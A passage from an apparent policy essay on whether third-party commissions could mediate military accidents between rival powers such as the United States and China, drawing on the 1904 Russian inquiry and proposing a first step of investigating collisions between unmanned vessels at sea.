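A country with independent knowledge of A's warning software would probably have obtained it by spying or from an ally, and neither source would make A more willing to accept that country as a mediator. Fey and Ramsay quote Kyle Beardsley's doubt that many intermediaries have better intelligence than the combatants and are also willing to share it.

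Great powers also dislike being judged. Russia accepted an inquiry in 1904 while it was losing a war against Japan and was in no position to fight Britain as well. The United States or China might feel less need to accept one after a drone accident, especially if its officers suspected the report would blame them. India's reaction in 2025 suggests a government may object even to the appearance of outside help. Beijing would probably object most strongly in a crisis over Taiwan.

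The mediator takes risks too. Hörner and colleagues' mediator must be ready to walk out, and a commission must be ready to publish an unwelcome finding. A small country that depends on trade with both the United States and China might soften its report to avoid offending either. If the two governments expected this, they would pay less attention to the report.

Rival governments might find it easier to start by letting a third party investigate accidents at sea. If an unmanned American vessel collided with a Chinese one in open water, a commission could examine the wrecks, the radar tracks and a short section of each vessel's log. Both navies would have secrets to protect, but far fewer than in a missile command post. The two governments could also see whether the commission kept those secrets before deciding whether to let it examine anything more sensitive.
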